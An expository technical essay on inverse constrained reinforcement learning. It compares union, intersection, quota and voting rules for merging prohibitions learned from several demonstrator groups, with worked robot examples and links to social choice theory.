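# Combining Constraints Learned from Different Groups of Demonstrators into One Agent Policy

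## Learned prohibitions and three rules for combining them

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that use records of people doing a task to infer what those people treat as off limits. In the simplest version, everyone in the record follows the same prohibitions, but real populations don't. Drivers in two countries, or staff in two hospitals, may behave consistently within their own group but rule out different things. An agent (a robot or program that acts) that works among all of them still needs a single way of behaving. Its designers can have it avoid anything that at least one group forbids, avoid only what every group forbids, or follow a vote by either the groups or models trained to predict how the groups' members would judge.

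### Rewards, policies and constraints

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a *state*, and takes an action. It then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also yields a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects the most reward on average, usually counting later rewards somewhat less.

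A constraint limits what the agent may do, whatever the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines a constraint as a set of pairs of situation and action. Imposing it removes those actions from the agent's options in those situations. In the paper's example, a generic model of driving allows speeds up to 500 km/h, and a speed limit removes all speeds above 100 km/h. Each pair is a prohibition, and a demonstrator group is a set of people whose recorded behavior the learner assumes to follow the same prohibitions.

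A soft constraint assigns a cost to each pair of situation and action and caps a policy's average total cost, so the agent can occasionally take a costly action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats an outright ban as the special case where the cap is the lowest possible cost, usually zero. It also restates the problem in terms of the occupancy measure, a list of how often a policy visits each pair. The list identifies the policy, and a cap on average cost becomes a linear inequality over its entries, which makes the mathematics much easier.

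### Inferring a prohibition from behavior

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain what people did, while the constrained variant takes the reward as known and looks for the missing constraint. Liu and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which the reward favors short paths. The algorithm first computes the direct path from start to goal. Because the demonstrators took a longer path, the algorithm marks the stretch they never entered as forbidden and computes the best remaining path. It repeats this process until its path matches theirs. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the marking step as choosing the constraint that best separates the situations the learned policy visits from those the experts visit.

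Scobee and Sastry use a statistical version, which assumes that a person chooses among the available paths with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the path's total reward. Under this assumption, it is surprising if nobody takes a high-reward path, and ruling that path out makes the recorded behavior more probable. The best constraint rules out the set of paths with the highest total probability without ruling out any path that a demonstrator took.

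Demonstrations rarely determine a unique set of prohibitions, because a region that no demonstrator entered may be forbidden or just out of the way. The usual approach is to choose the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations.

A penalty can also explain why demonstrators avoid something, but it can lead to different behavior than a ban when the agent moves somewhere new. The following example adds numbers to a case from Liu and colleagues. The short path earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the short path explains their choice. In a new place where the detour earns only 8, the penalized short path is worth 8.5, so the agent takes it, whereas a learned ban would still keep the agent off it. This is a good reason to learn bans if the demonstrators had a ban in mind. If they only mildly disliked the short path, the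 learner has turned their preference into an absolute rule.

### A delivery robot and three groups

Suppose a delivery robot has five ways to get through a building, and three groups of people forbid different ones.

| Option | Reward | Groups that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) cut through a queue | 10 | A, B, C |
| (b) pass between two people talking | 8 | A, C |
| (c) pass close behind a seated person | 6 | B |
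| (d) share a lift | 4 | C |
| (e) wait | 1 | none |

The robot would choose c if it served only group A or only group C, and b if it served only group B.

To write the combining rules down, let $X$ be the set of all options (in a longer task, all pairs of situation and action), and let $F_i$ be the subset that group $i$ forbids, for groups $1$ to $n$. Under the union rule the agent must avoid everything that at least one group prohibits:

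$$F_{\cup} = F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_n.$$

Under the intersection rule it must avoid only what every group prohibits:

$$F_{\cap} = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n.$$

A quota rule sets a number $q$ and has the agent avoid whatever at least $q$ groups prohibit:

$$F_q = \{x \in X : x \in F_i \text{ for at least } q \text{ groups } i\}.$$

This is the union rule when $q = 1$, the intersection rule when $q = n$, and the majority rule when $q$ is just above half of $n$.

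It matters a great deal what the union is a union *of*. Write $P_i = X \setminus F_i$ for what group $i$ permits. An option escapes the union of the prohibitions exactly when no group forbids it, which is to say when every group permits it, so

$$X \setminus (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) = P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n.$$

The union of the groups' prohibitions is therefore the intersection of what they permit. "Take the intersection" is ambiguous because it gives the strictest rule when applied to permissions and the laxest when applied to prohibitions. More generally, with $n$ groups, requiring $q$ votes to forbid an option is the same as requiring $n - q + 1$ votes to permit it. Under majority rule with three groups, forbidding and permitting each take two votes. With four groups, forbidding takes three votes and permitting takes two, so a tie permits the option.

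The union rule forbids a, b, c and d, so the robot can only wait, earning a reward of 1 and breaking no prohibitions. If C had also forbidden waiting, the robot would have no permitted action. The majority rule forbids a and b, so the robot passes behind the seated person, earning 6 and breaking B's prohibition. The intersection rule forbids only a, so the robot walks between the two people talking, earning 8 and breaking the prohibitions of both A and C.

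Constraint learning already uses the union rule *within* a group. Scobee and Sastry build a compound constraint by taking the union of simpler ones, since an agent that must respect two conditions must avoid whatever violates either. Taking the union across groups is mathematically the same operation, but it also imposes each group's prohibitions on the others. Group B, for example, would get a robot that refuses to share lifts, which B never asked for.

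Pooling, which means training one constraint model on all groups' demonstrations without marking who gave which, can also erase group differences before anyone chooses a rule. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single demonstration that violates a candidate constraint rules it out. B's walks between people talking would rule out a ban on b for everyone, A's trips would rule out a ban on c, and any lift ride by A or B would rule out a ban on d. Only a would remain forbidden, so pooling with this method comes close to the intersection rule, provided each group's demonstrations include everything it permits.

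### When the learned sets are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the sets $F_i$ are correct, but the robot example shows how easily they could be wrong. Suppose the learner watches only this one scene, and people always take their best permitted option. Members of B walk between the people talking. This reveals their ban on a, which has a higher reward, but not their ban on c, which has a lower reward than the option they chose. The learner misses C's ban on the lift for the same reason. It therefore infers {a, b} for A, {a} for B and {a, b} for C. The union rule, supposedly the safest, then permits c and sends the robot close behind the seated person, which B actually prohibits.

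Demonstrations from varied situations help. If B's members were filmed when b was unavailable and nobody was standing in the corridor to talk, they would take the lift for 4 and pass up c at 6. It also helps if demonstrators don't always choose the best option. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, people who permitted c but otherwise shared B's views would choose it about 12% of the time, so the chance of never seeing c in fifty trips is about one in 500.

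Such errors affect the three rules very differently. Suppose that, for a given option, the learner has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong about each of three groups.

| | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups forbid it, and the combined rule does too | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| No group forbids it, but the combined rule does | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |

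So the union rule almost never loses a shared prohibition, but nearly half the time it adds one that no group holds. The intersection rule has the opposite fault, which can be serious. If the learner misses only B's ban on queue-cutting, the three learned sets have no prohibition in common, and the robot cuts through the queue even though every group forbids it. It is generous to assume that the learner's errors are independent across groups, since one algorithm applied to three similar sets of recordings will tend to miss the same prohibitions in each.

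### From quotas to voting

The three set rules are voting rules, and mathematicians have studied them as such. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies how to merge several people's graphs, where a graph is a set of links between pairs of points. A set of prohibitions is also a set of pairs, so the paper's definitions and the following result apply to it too. A quota rule bans an option when at least a fixed number of groups forbid it. A rule is a quota rule exactly when it treats all groups equally, an extra vote to forbid an option never lifts a ban on it, and the verdict on an option depends only on which groups forbid that option. The result follows because the third property lets the rule consider only which groups forbid the option, equal treatment reduces that to how many do, and the second property means that if some number is enough for a ban, any larger number is too.

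That number can differ between options. A designer might let one group's prohibition be enough to stop the robot from touching people, but require a majority for lifts. If the rule must treat all options alike, the same $q$ applies to every option.

Endriss and Grandi call the property of judging each option separately very demanding. It also has a drawback for an agent, because the result of the vote on b does not depend on whether c will still be available. In this item-by-item vote, the groups vote on each prohibition, and the agent then optimizes within the prohibitions that pass. In a policy-level vote, the groups instead judge or rank whole policies. The robot makes only one choice, so each option counts as a policy, and even here the form of the ballot changes the outcome. If each group approves every option it permits, waiting wins with three approvals, and c and d get two each. If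 each group names its favorite among the options it permits, c wins with the votes of A and C.

Social choice theory is the general study of such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones. The field goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in 18th-century France. Condorcet noticed that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even when every individual's ranking is consistent. Kenneth Arrow generalized the problem in the middle of the 20th century, proving that with three or more alternatives, no method of combining rankings meets five seemingly plausible requirements at once. For a yes-or-no question, however, Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule is the only method that accepts every pattern of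 votes, treats voters alike, treats the two answers alike and responds in the right direction when a voter switches.

The union and intersection rules fail May's requirement that a rule treat both answers alike. Under the union rule, one vote is enough to forbid an action and only a unanimous vote permits it. The intersection rule does the reverse. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a lopsided rule can be justified when there is a presumption in favor of one answer, such as the presumption of innocence. Choosing between union and intersection largely means choosing such a presumption, and the right choice is plausibly different for a robot that might injure someone than for one that might be rude.

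Condorcet also gave the best-known argument that majorities get things right. If each voter is independently more likely than not to be correct, a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The 89.6% in the table, from learners that are right 80% of the time, is a small example. The theorem applies only to questions of fact, such as whether group B forbids passing behind seated people. It doesn't help determine whether there is a fact about which group is right, A or B.

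### Letting models of people vote

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) credits *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) with first connecting computational social choice to ethical decisions. Greene and colleagues worried that when people and machines decide things together, adding up their preferences might produce a choice that violates basic ethical principles. They asked whether to represent the principles as the preferences of an additional "dummy agent" or treat them separately. (One difficulty with the dummy agent is that the others can outvote it.) They also noted that elections usually have many voters and a handful of candidates, while an artificial agent may face few voters and an enormous number of options built from combinations of features. They did not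 propose that learned models of people should cast the votes.

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) suggests that designers could use the values of one person or group, or some aggregate. In a parenthesis, it mentions modeling each person's moral values separately and having the models vote on the available options, or using only the moral values common to everyone. Applied to prohibitions, using only the common values is the intersection rule.

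The proposed models learn from people's judgments, whereas inverse constrained reinforcement learning learns from their behavior. People label described dilemmas as right or wrong, the designers encode each dilemma as a list of features, such as lives at risk or who was at fault, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. A classifier trained on one person's or one group's answers becomes a voter model, which predicts how they would judge a new case and votes on their behalf. Judgments and behavior can conflict, since many people do things they condemn.

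Conitzer and colleagues argue that such an aggregate might be morally better than any individual because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. This is Condorcet's argument again, and it has the same limits. Outvoting B corrects its objection to passing behind seated people if the objection is a mistake, but overrides B's members if it is a norm they live by. We can't tell from the vote count which is the case.

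Noothigattu and colleagues later built a voting system of this kind from the answers of 1.3 million people. Researchers then extended the idea to language models, which companies commonly train by having people compare pairs of answers and fitting a scoring function, called a reward model, to the comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. A representative sample of simulated people then votes, either to produce training data or each time a user asks something. The paper also considers Greene and colleagues' idea of treating ethical principles as the voters.

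*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reward model training implicitly applies a voting rule. Under idealized conditions (unlimited data, and a score for each answer that can take any value), a single reward model fitted to comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda's method. An answer scores well if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, which favors answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. Pooling demonstrations also applies an implicit rule, but that rule is the intersection rather than Borda's. Some of the work the paper surveys keeps the disagreement visible by clustering the people who give feedback and fitting a separate reward model to each cluster.

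## Learning experiments with pooled and separated demonstrators

Maximum likelihood constraint inference, which Scobee and Sastry published in 2019, learns only prohibitions that no demonstration breaks. Pooling demonstrations can therefore erase differences between groups, and a designer who trains on everyone's recordings at once has already chosen a rule for combining the groups' constraints.

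### How the likelihood picks prohibitions

The learner starts with a reward, a model of the task that leaves out the unknown prohibitions, and $N$ recorded trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. For any candidate set of prohibitions $C$, it computes how probable the recordings would be if people had to respect $C$:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{a_C(\xi_k)\, e^{R(\xi_k)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi} a_C(\xi)\, e^{R(\xi)}.$$

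Here $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ are the recorded trajectories, $R$ is again total reward, and $a_C(\xi)$ is 1 if trajectory $\xi$ breaks no prohibition in $C$ and 0 otherwise. The normalizing term $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over every trajectory that $C$ allows, so the probabilities sum to one. If all candidate sets are equally plausible beforehand, the best set is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

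The recordings and their rewards are fixed, so $C$ can affect the likelihood in only two ways. Banning something that nobody did shrinks $Z(C)$ and makes every recording more probable, but banning something that even one person did makes the whole likelihood zero, because one factor in the product is zero.

Suppose there are three routes with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and ten recorded trips all take the middle one. With no prohibitions, $Z = e^2 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 11.1$, and each trip has a probability of about 24%. Banning the best route lowers $Z$ to 3.7 and raises that probability to 73%, which makes the ten trips together about 57,000 times more probable. Banning the worst route as well makes them another 23 times more probable, though people may have avoided that route only because its reward is low.

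Likelihood alone is therefore always highest when everything that nobody did is banned. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search over small candidates, each of which bans one state, action or feature (a property such as a type of terrain). At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most probability from the trajectories still allowed. It stops when a new ban reduces the KL divergence between the recordings and its predictions by less than a set threshold. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the example, the gain from a ban is the drop in $\log Z$, which is 1.09 for the best route and 0.31 for the worst. At the paper's preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would accept both bans, while at 0.5 it would accept only the ban on the best route.

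A greedy search can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ steps it has removed at least $1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ candidates would remove. This fraction is always above 63%.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found banned states, actions and features but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Because the goal lay to the right, demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method often inferred bans that didn't exist. In recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, it found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells.

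### What pooling does to the learned set

The zero in the product is what matters when several groups supply the recordings. Let $V_i$ be the pairs of situation and action that appear in group $i$'s demonstrations. Group $i$ does only what it permits, so $V_i$ lies inside $P_i$. A set $C$ learned from the pooled recordings can't contain anything that anyone did:

$$C \cap (V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n) = \emptyset.$$

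If each group's demonstrations include everything it permits, then $V_i = P_i$, and

$$C \subseteq X \setminus (P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_n) = F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_n.$$

So pooling can yield at most the prohibitions that all the groups share. It will often yield fewer, because the method misses bans on things that nobody wanted to do. If the recordings are less complete, $C$ can also contain options that some group permits but didn't happen to use. Pooling can then keep a ban that only some groups hold, but it can also produce one that no group holds, and the recordings don't show which is which.

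The sizes of the groups hardly affect whether a ban survives. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 recorded trips come from a group that forbids a shortcut, and the other 20 come from a group that takes it one time in ten. The chance that at least one of those 20 trips uses the shortcut is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and one such trip is enough to remove the ban. A vote weighted by group size would have kept the ban.

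Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that violations in the demonstrations can lead to a less restrictive set of constraints. They hoped to relax the requirement that demonstrations contain no violations in future work, with unsuccessful demonstrations mixed in with successful ones in mind. A method that tolerated violations would keep a large group's ban in place when a small group broke it, but only by treating the small group's behavior as error.

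Many newer methods instead train a neural network to distinguish the demonstrators' behavior from that of an agent that pursues the reward. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, derived what an ideal network of this kind would learn. In the first round of training, it gives each state $s$ the cost

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{dem}}(s)},$$

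where $\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)$ is how often an unrestricted agent visits the state and $\rho_{\text{dem}}(s)$ is how often the demonstrators do, taken over all of them together. The cost is infinite only where no demonstrator ever goes, so outright bans again shrink to the intersection.

Their proof assumes that everyone follows the same constraint, but the formula also suggests what happens when groups differ. Suppose one group visits a region as often as an unrestricted agent would, and everyone else stays out. If that group supplies half of the data, the region's cost is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. If it supplies 1%, the cost is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. In practice, designers have to pick a cutoff. Qadri and colleagues limited their network's output to between −1 and 1 and treated states above 0.6 as unsafe. When groups disagree, such a cutoff in effect treats a region as safe only if the groups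 that visit it supplied enough of the data, whether or not anyone intended this.

### When pooling is the right choice

If the demonstrators all follow the same prohibitions, the intersection is that shared set, and pooling their demonstrations is a good way to find it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls for a penalty, and the learner had to work out where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks with different destinations. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while a network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze.

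They also trained ten separate networks and combined the outputs by either averaging them or taking the maximum. Neither method produced a usable map. Taking the maximum is the union rule, since it marks a cell as a wall if any network does. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a combining rule directly. It seems fairly clear that the union fails because each network bans places its own demonstrators had no reason to visit, and the union keeps all of those mistakes.

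Pooling corrects these errors because a demonstrator who crosses a cell on one task shows that no wall stands there on any task. This inference holds only because the tasks share a maze. If group A's members cross a room, that doesn't show whether group B permits it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pooling demonstrators who have the same prohibitions, and it shows a risk of taking unions of badly learned sets, but it doesn't test the union rule on real disagreements. Kim and colleagues' algorithm also considers only constraints that the demonstrators on every task satisfy on average. Applied to groups that differ, it would discard a prohibition that one group follows if another group doesn't.

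Later work has mostly kept the assumption of a shared constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* adopts Kim and colleagues' approach. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need for recordings of unsafe behavior. Its method learns how the system moves, generates trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of what the constraint forbids. Pooling groups could cause a new problem here, because a trajectory generated from A's demonstrations might be something B's members do, and the learner would then count the same behavior as both safe and unsafe.

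*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) replaces the hard ban with a balance between caution and reward. This may work better when demonstrators are inconsistent, but it still doesn't record whose prohibition the agent relaxes in exchange for reward.

### Sorting the demonstrators first

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 main methods of constraint learning, only four of which handle more than one demonstrator or agent. One of the four lets agents that act together have individual constraints, but assumes that satisfying one agent's constraints doesn't conflict with what the others do. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the method built for demonstrators with conflicting constraints, which takes unlabeled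 recordings and sorts them before learning any constraint.

The algorithm sorts trajectories using the occupancy measure, the rate at which a policy visits each pair of situation and action. Two types of demonstrator with different policies must visit these pairs at different rates. A neural network called a density estimator learns the rates for each type. The algorithm then sums the logarithms of each type's rates along a trajectory and assigns the trajectory to the type with the highest total. For each type, it fits a function that gives the probability that an action is permissible, using the same likelihood principle as Scobee and Sastry. It then trains one policy per type under that type's constraint, with an extra term that keeps the policies distinct. It repeats these steps until the policies reproduce the recorded trajectories.

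Scoring whole trajectories matters because different types often behave alike at any one moment. Qiao and colleagues compared their method with a variant that sorted individual situation-action pairs, which often failed to reach the destination on 7-by-7 grids. Two baselines that pooled all the recordings recovered only one constraint on each grid, although the demonstrators followed two or three.

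They then simulated four robots, each with two types that had opposing limits. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, one type had to stay out of $x \leq -3$ and the other out of $x \geq 3$. The intersection of these forbidden areas is empty, while forbidding their union would confine the robot to the strip between them. The table compares Qiao and colleagues' method with a pooled baseline called MEICRL, listing type 1 before type 2. The reward counts only what the robot earned before its first violation.

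| Robot | Violations, pooled | Violations, sorted | Reward, pooled | Reward, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 49 / 3,450 | 6,120 / 3,060 |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 18,000 / 3,310 | 21,300 / 21,700 |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% | 201 / 0.8 | 407 / 648 |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% | 26 / 73 | 898 / 1,530 |

Sorting the demonstrators clearly helps, though the swimmer and the walker still broke their limits often. With three training runs per method, the nonzero violation rates are uncertain by around 20 percentage points. For the ant, the pooled baseline never broke one type's limit but broke the other's in two thirds of runs. This could mean that it learned one type's constraint, or that it learned no constraint and simply ran in one direction.

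The method also recovered the separate constraints when Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of the trajectories in the first round. In a preliminary test based on recordings of German highways, one type of car kept at least 20 meters from other cars and the other at least 40. The learned policies for the first type always kept more than 20 meters, and those for the second mostly kept more than 40.

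The result is one policy per type, which is what a manufacturer of both cars and trucks needs. A single agent serving both types still needs a rule for combining the constraints, which Qiao and colleagues don't propose. In the highway case, the union rule would require 40 meters and the intersection rule 20. With the opposed limits, the choice is between the narrow strip and no limit.

Some differences between learned constraints may reflect the demonstrators' equipment more than their norms. Qadri and colleagues show that constraint learning tends to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. A collision becomes inevitable sooner for a truck that brakes slowly than for a car, so the truck's driver must avoid more states even if both drivers object only to collisions. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each kind of vehicle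 and taking the minimum, which amounts to the intersection rule. The result should approximate the collisions themselves. This seems a sound reason to use the intersection rule, but it applies only when the groups agree about what counts as failure.

### Different prohibitions or different tastes

Qiao and colleagues give all types the same reward and attribute their differences to different constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, MOCI, which instead assumes that everyone follows the same hard constraints and behaves differently because of different preferences.

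MOCI takes unlabeled trajectories and a preset number of preference types, $K$. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, then adjusts each type's preference weights to fit the trajectories that type probably produced. Next it searches greedily for shared prohibitions, as Scobee and Sastry's method does, considering only states that no demonstrator visited. It prohibits the state whose exclusion most improves the likelihood of all the trajectories together, then repeats the cycle.

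The test used a small grid with grass, rocks and water. Ten trajectories came from a simulated walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences and the ban on water, but it also banned some harmless cells that neither walker had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for a neural method. If each cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, these errors equal less than one, about six and about nine wrong cells out of 25.

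Separating the preference types seems to contribute little to this advantage. Over 50 random datasets, the error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and the standard deviations were larger than either figure. The advantage more likely comes from MOCI learning the rewards, which the maximum likelihood baseline takes as given. The number of types probably matters little because the search can ban only unvisited states, and those are the same however the algorithm sorts the walkers.

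Because of the same restriction, MOCI applies the intersection rule to prohibitions and treats everything else as a preference. A prohibition that only some demonstrators hold therefore can't become a constraint. Suppose the grass walkers regard a rocky area as forbidden, perhaps because it is a burial ground, but the rock walkers cross it. MOCI will model the grass walkers' detours as a dislike of rocks, and an agent that uses those weights will cross the burial ground whenever the detour gets long enough.

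Shah and colleagues hope to use MOCI in cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but weigh survival against quality of life differently. Much of that variation is probably preference, but a patient who refuses a treatment on principle would look like one who just strongly dislikes it.

### Mixing policies that each group accepts

The methods so far mostly learn outright bans. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, work with soft constraints, and their method, CoCoRL, doesn't need to know what reward the demonstrators were pursuing. It relies on the fact that a policy's average cost is linear in its occupancy measure. If policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both keep cost $J$ within a limit $\xi$, then a mixture that follows $\pi_1$ a share $\lambda$ of the time costs

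$$\lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_2) \leq \xi.$$

Any mixture of safe policies is safe, so CoCoRL permits every policy whose average behavior matches some mixture of the demonstrated policies. These policies form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions about the constraints.

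In simulated 10-by-10 grids, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, while methods that tried to learn the constraints as reward penalties did not. In a driving simulation, it learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection and then had to drive straight. It stayed safe and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no policy within the hull, the car stood still before the intersection by default. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to recombining past behavior may do very badly on new tasks.

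The proof requires every demonstrator to follow the same constraints. Suppose instead that two groups, A and B, have different constraints for a hospital robot. Each group assigns a cost of 1 to a trip through its own quiet ward and accepts an average cost of at most 0.2. Policy 1 always goes through B's ward, and policy 2 always goes through A's.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, demonstrated by A | 0 | 1 |
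| Policy 2, demonstrated by B | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each group demonstrates a policy that is safe by its own standard, but the even mixture breaks both limits. No other proportion meets both limits, because the two costs always add up to 1 and the limits add up to only 0.4. If the robot follows policy 1 between 20% and 80% of the time, both groups reject the result.

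This doesn't contradict CoCoRL's theorem, which assumes that the demonstrators share constraints. But CoCoRL accepts unlabeled demonstrations, so a designer could pool the two groups without noticing the problem. The outcome would be even laxer than applying the intersection rule to whole policies, which at least forbids a policy that every group rejects.

A designer who knows which group gave which demonstrations can build a separate hull for each group and allow only policies that lie in all of the hulls. The guarantee then holds for every group, provided the members of each group share the same constraints. In the hospital example, each hull contains a single policy and the two hulls don't overlap, so no policy has the guarantee until the groups also demonstrate a policy they both accept, such as a detour around both wards.

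## What each rule does to the set of permitted policies

The hospital robot had no policy that both groups would accept, and outright bans can cause the same problem. Under the union rule, the delivery robot could only wait, so if group C also forbids waiting, the robot has no permitted option.

### When a rule leaves nothing

Majority rule can fail in the same way. Suppose three groups each permit only one of three options, and no two groups permit the same one. Each option is then forbidden by two of the three groups, so majority rule bans them all, even though each group alone would have left the robot one option.

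A high enough quota always prevents this. Let $n$ groups judge $m$ options, and let each group permit at least one. The groups then give at least $n$ permissions in total, so some option must receive at least $\lceil n/m \rceil$ of them (that is, $n/m$ rounded up). At most $n - \lceil n/m \rceil$ groups forbid that option, and it survives any quota of

$$q \geq n - \lceil n/m \rceil + 1.$$

With nine groups and three options, the quota must be at least seven to guarantee that at least one option stays permitted. Six isn't enough, because three groups might permit only the first option, three only the second and three only the third, and then six groups forbid each one. With two options the formula gives a bare majority, so majority rule is safe. Once there are at least as many options as groups, only the intersection rule guarantees a permitted option. These quotas are set for the worst case,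 and real groups usually permit many of the same options.

When an agent acts over many steps, the union rule can also ban many actions that no group forbids. Suppose a storeroom has two exits, and group A forbids the left one while group B forbids the right one. Neither group forbids going in, but a robot that goes in can't get out without breaking a prohibition. Its planner therefore has to treat entering as banned, along with any earlier action that might lead there. If every route to the destination runs through the storeroom, the robot can't make the delivery at all.

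### Voting on each shortcut or on the whole route

Suppose a task has three steps, each with a shortcut worth 1 point of reward. Group A forbids the first shortcut, group B the second and group C the third. If the groups vote on each shortcut separately under majority rule, every shortcut passes by two votes to one. The agent then takes all three, and every group rejects the resulting policy because it includes the shortcut that group forbids.

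If the groups instead vote on whole policies, a majority accepts any policy that takes at most one shortcut. The table shows how many shortcuts the best permitted policy takes under each rule.

| Rule | Item-by-item vote | Policy-level vote |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 3 | 1 |
| Intersection | 3 | 2 |

The two levels always agree for the union rule. Let $U(\pi)$ be the set of situation-action pairs that policy $\pi$ ever uses, and suppose group $i$ accepts $\pi$ when $U(\pi)$ contains nothing from the group's forbidden set $F_i$. A policy avoids $F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n$ exactly when it avoids each $F_i$, so it obeys the combined bans exactly when every group accepts it.

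For the intersection rule, the item-by-item version requires the policy to avoid only what all the groups forbid. The policy-level version is stricter, since it requires at least one group to accept the whole policy. The same is true for every quota $q$ above one. If fewer than $q$ groups reject a policy, then fewer than $q$ groups forbid any single thing it does, so a policy that passes the policy-level vote also passes the item-by-item vote. But as the shortcuts show, a policy can pass the item-by-item vote even when $q$ or more groups reject it as a whole.

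Social choice theorists have known a milder form of this problem for decades. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. Two voters favor all three proposals, and the other three each favor only one, a different one for each voter. Every proposal passes by three votes to two. But the last three voters each disagree with two of the three results, so a majority would vote for the opposite package, which rejects all three proposals. This is Anscombe's paradox. In the more general Ostrogorski paradox, the package of majority decisions loses to some other package, which need not be its opposite. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Rae and Daudt named that paradox in 1976 and presented it as a dilemma between two equally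 desirable procedures.

Voters in these paradoxes reject a package only when they disagree with more than half of it, whereas a group with an outright ban rejects a policy after one violation. The known safeguards depend on the voters' more forgiving standard. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the issues. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result from Laffond and Lainé that also rules out the paradox when any two voters disagree on less than about 41% of the issues. If ten groups each forbid a different one of ten shortcuts, both conditions hold, because every shortcut passes with 90% of the vote and any two groups disagree on only 20% of the issues. All ten groups still reject the resulting policy because it allows the shortcut each one forbids.

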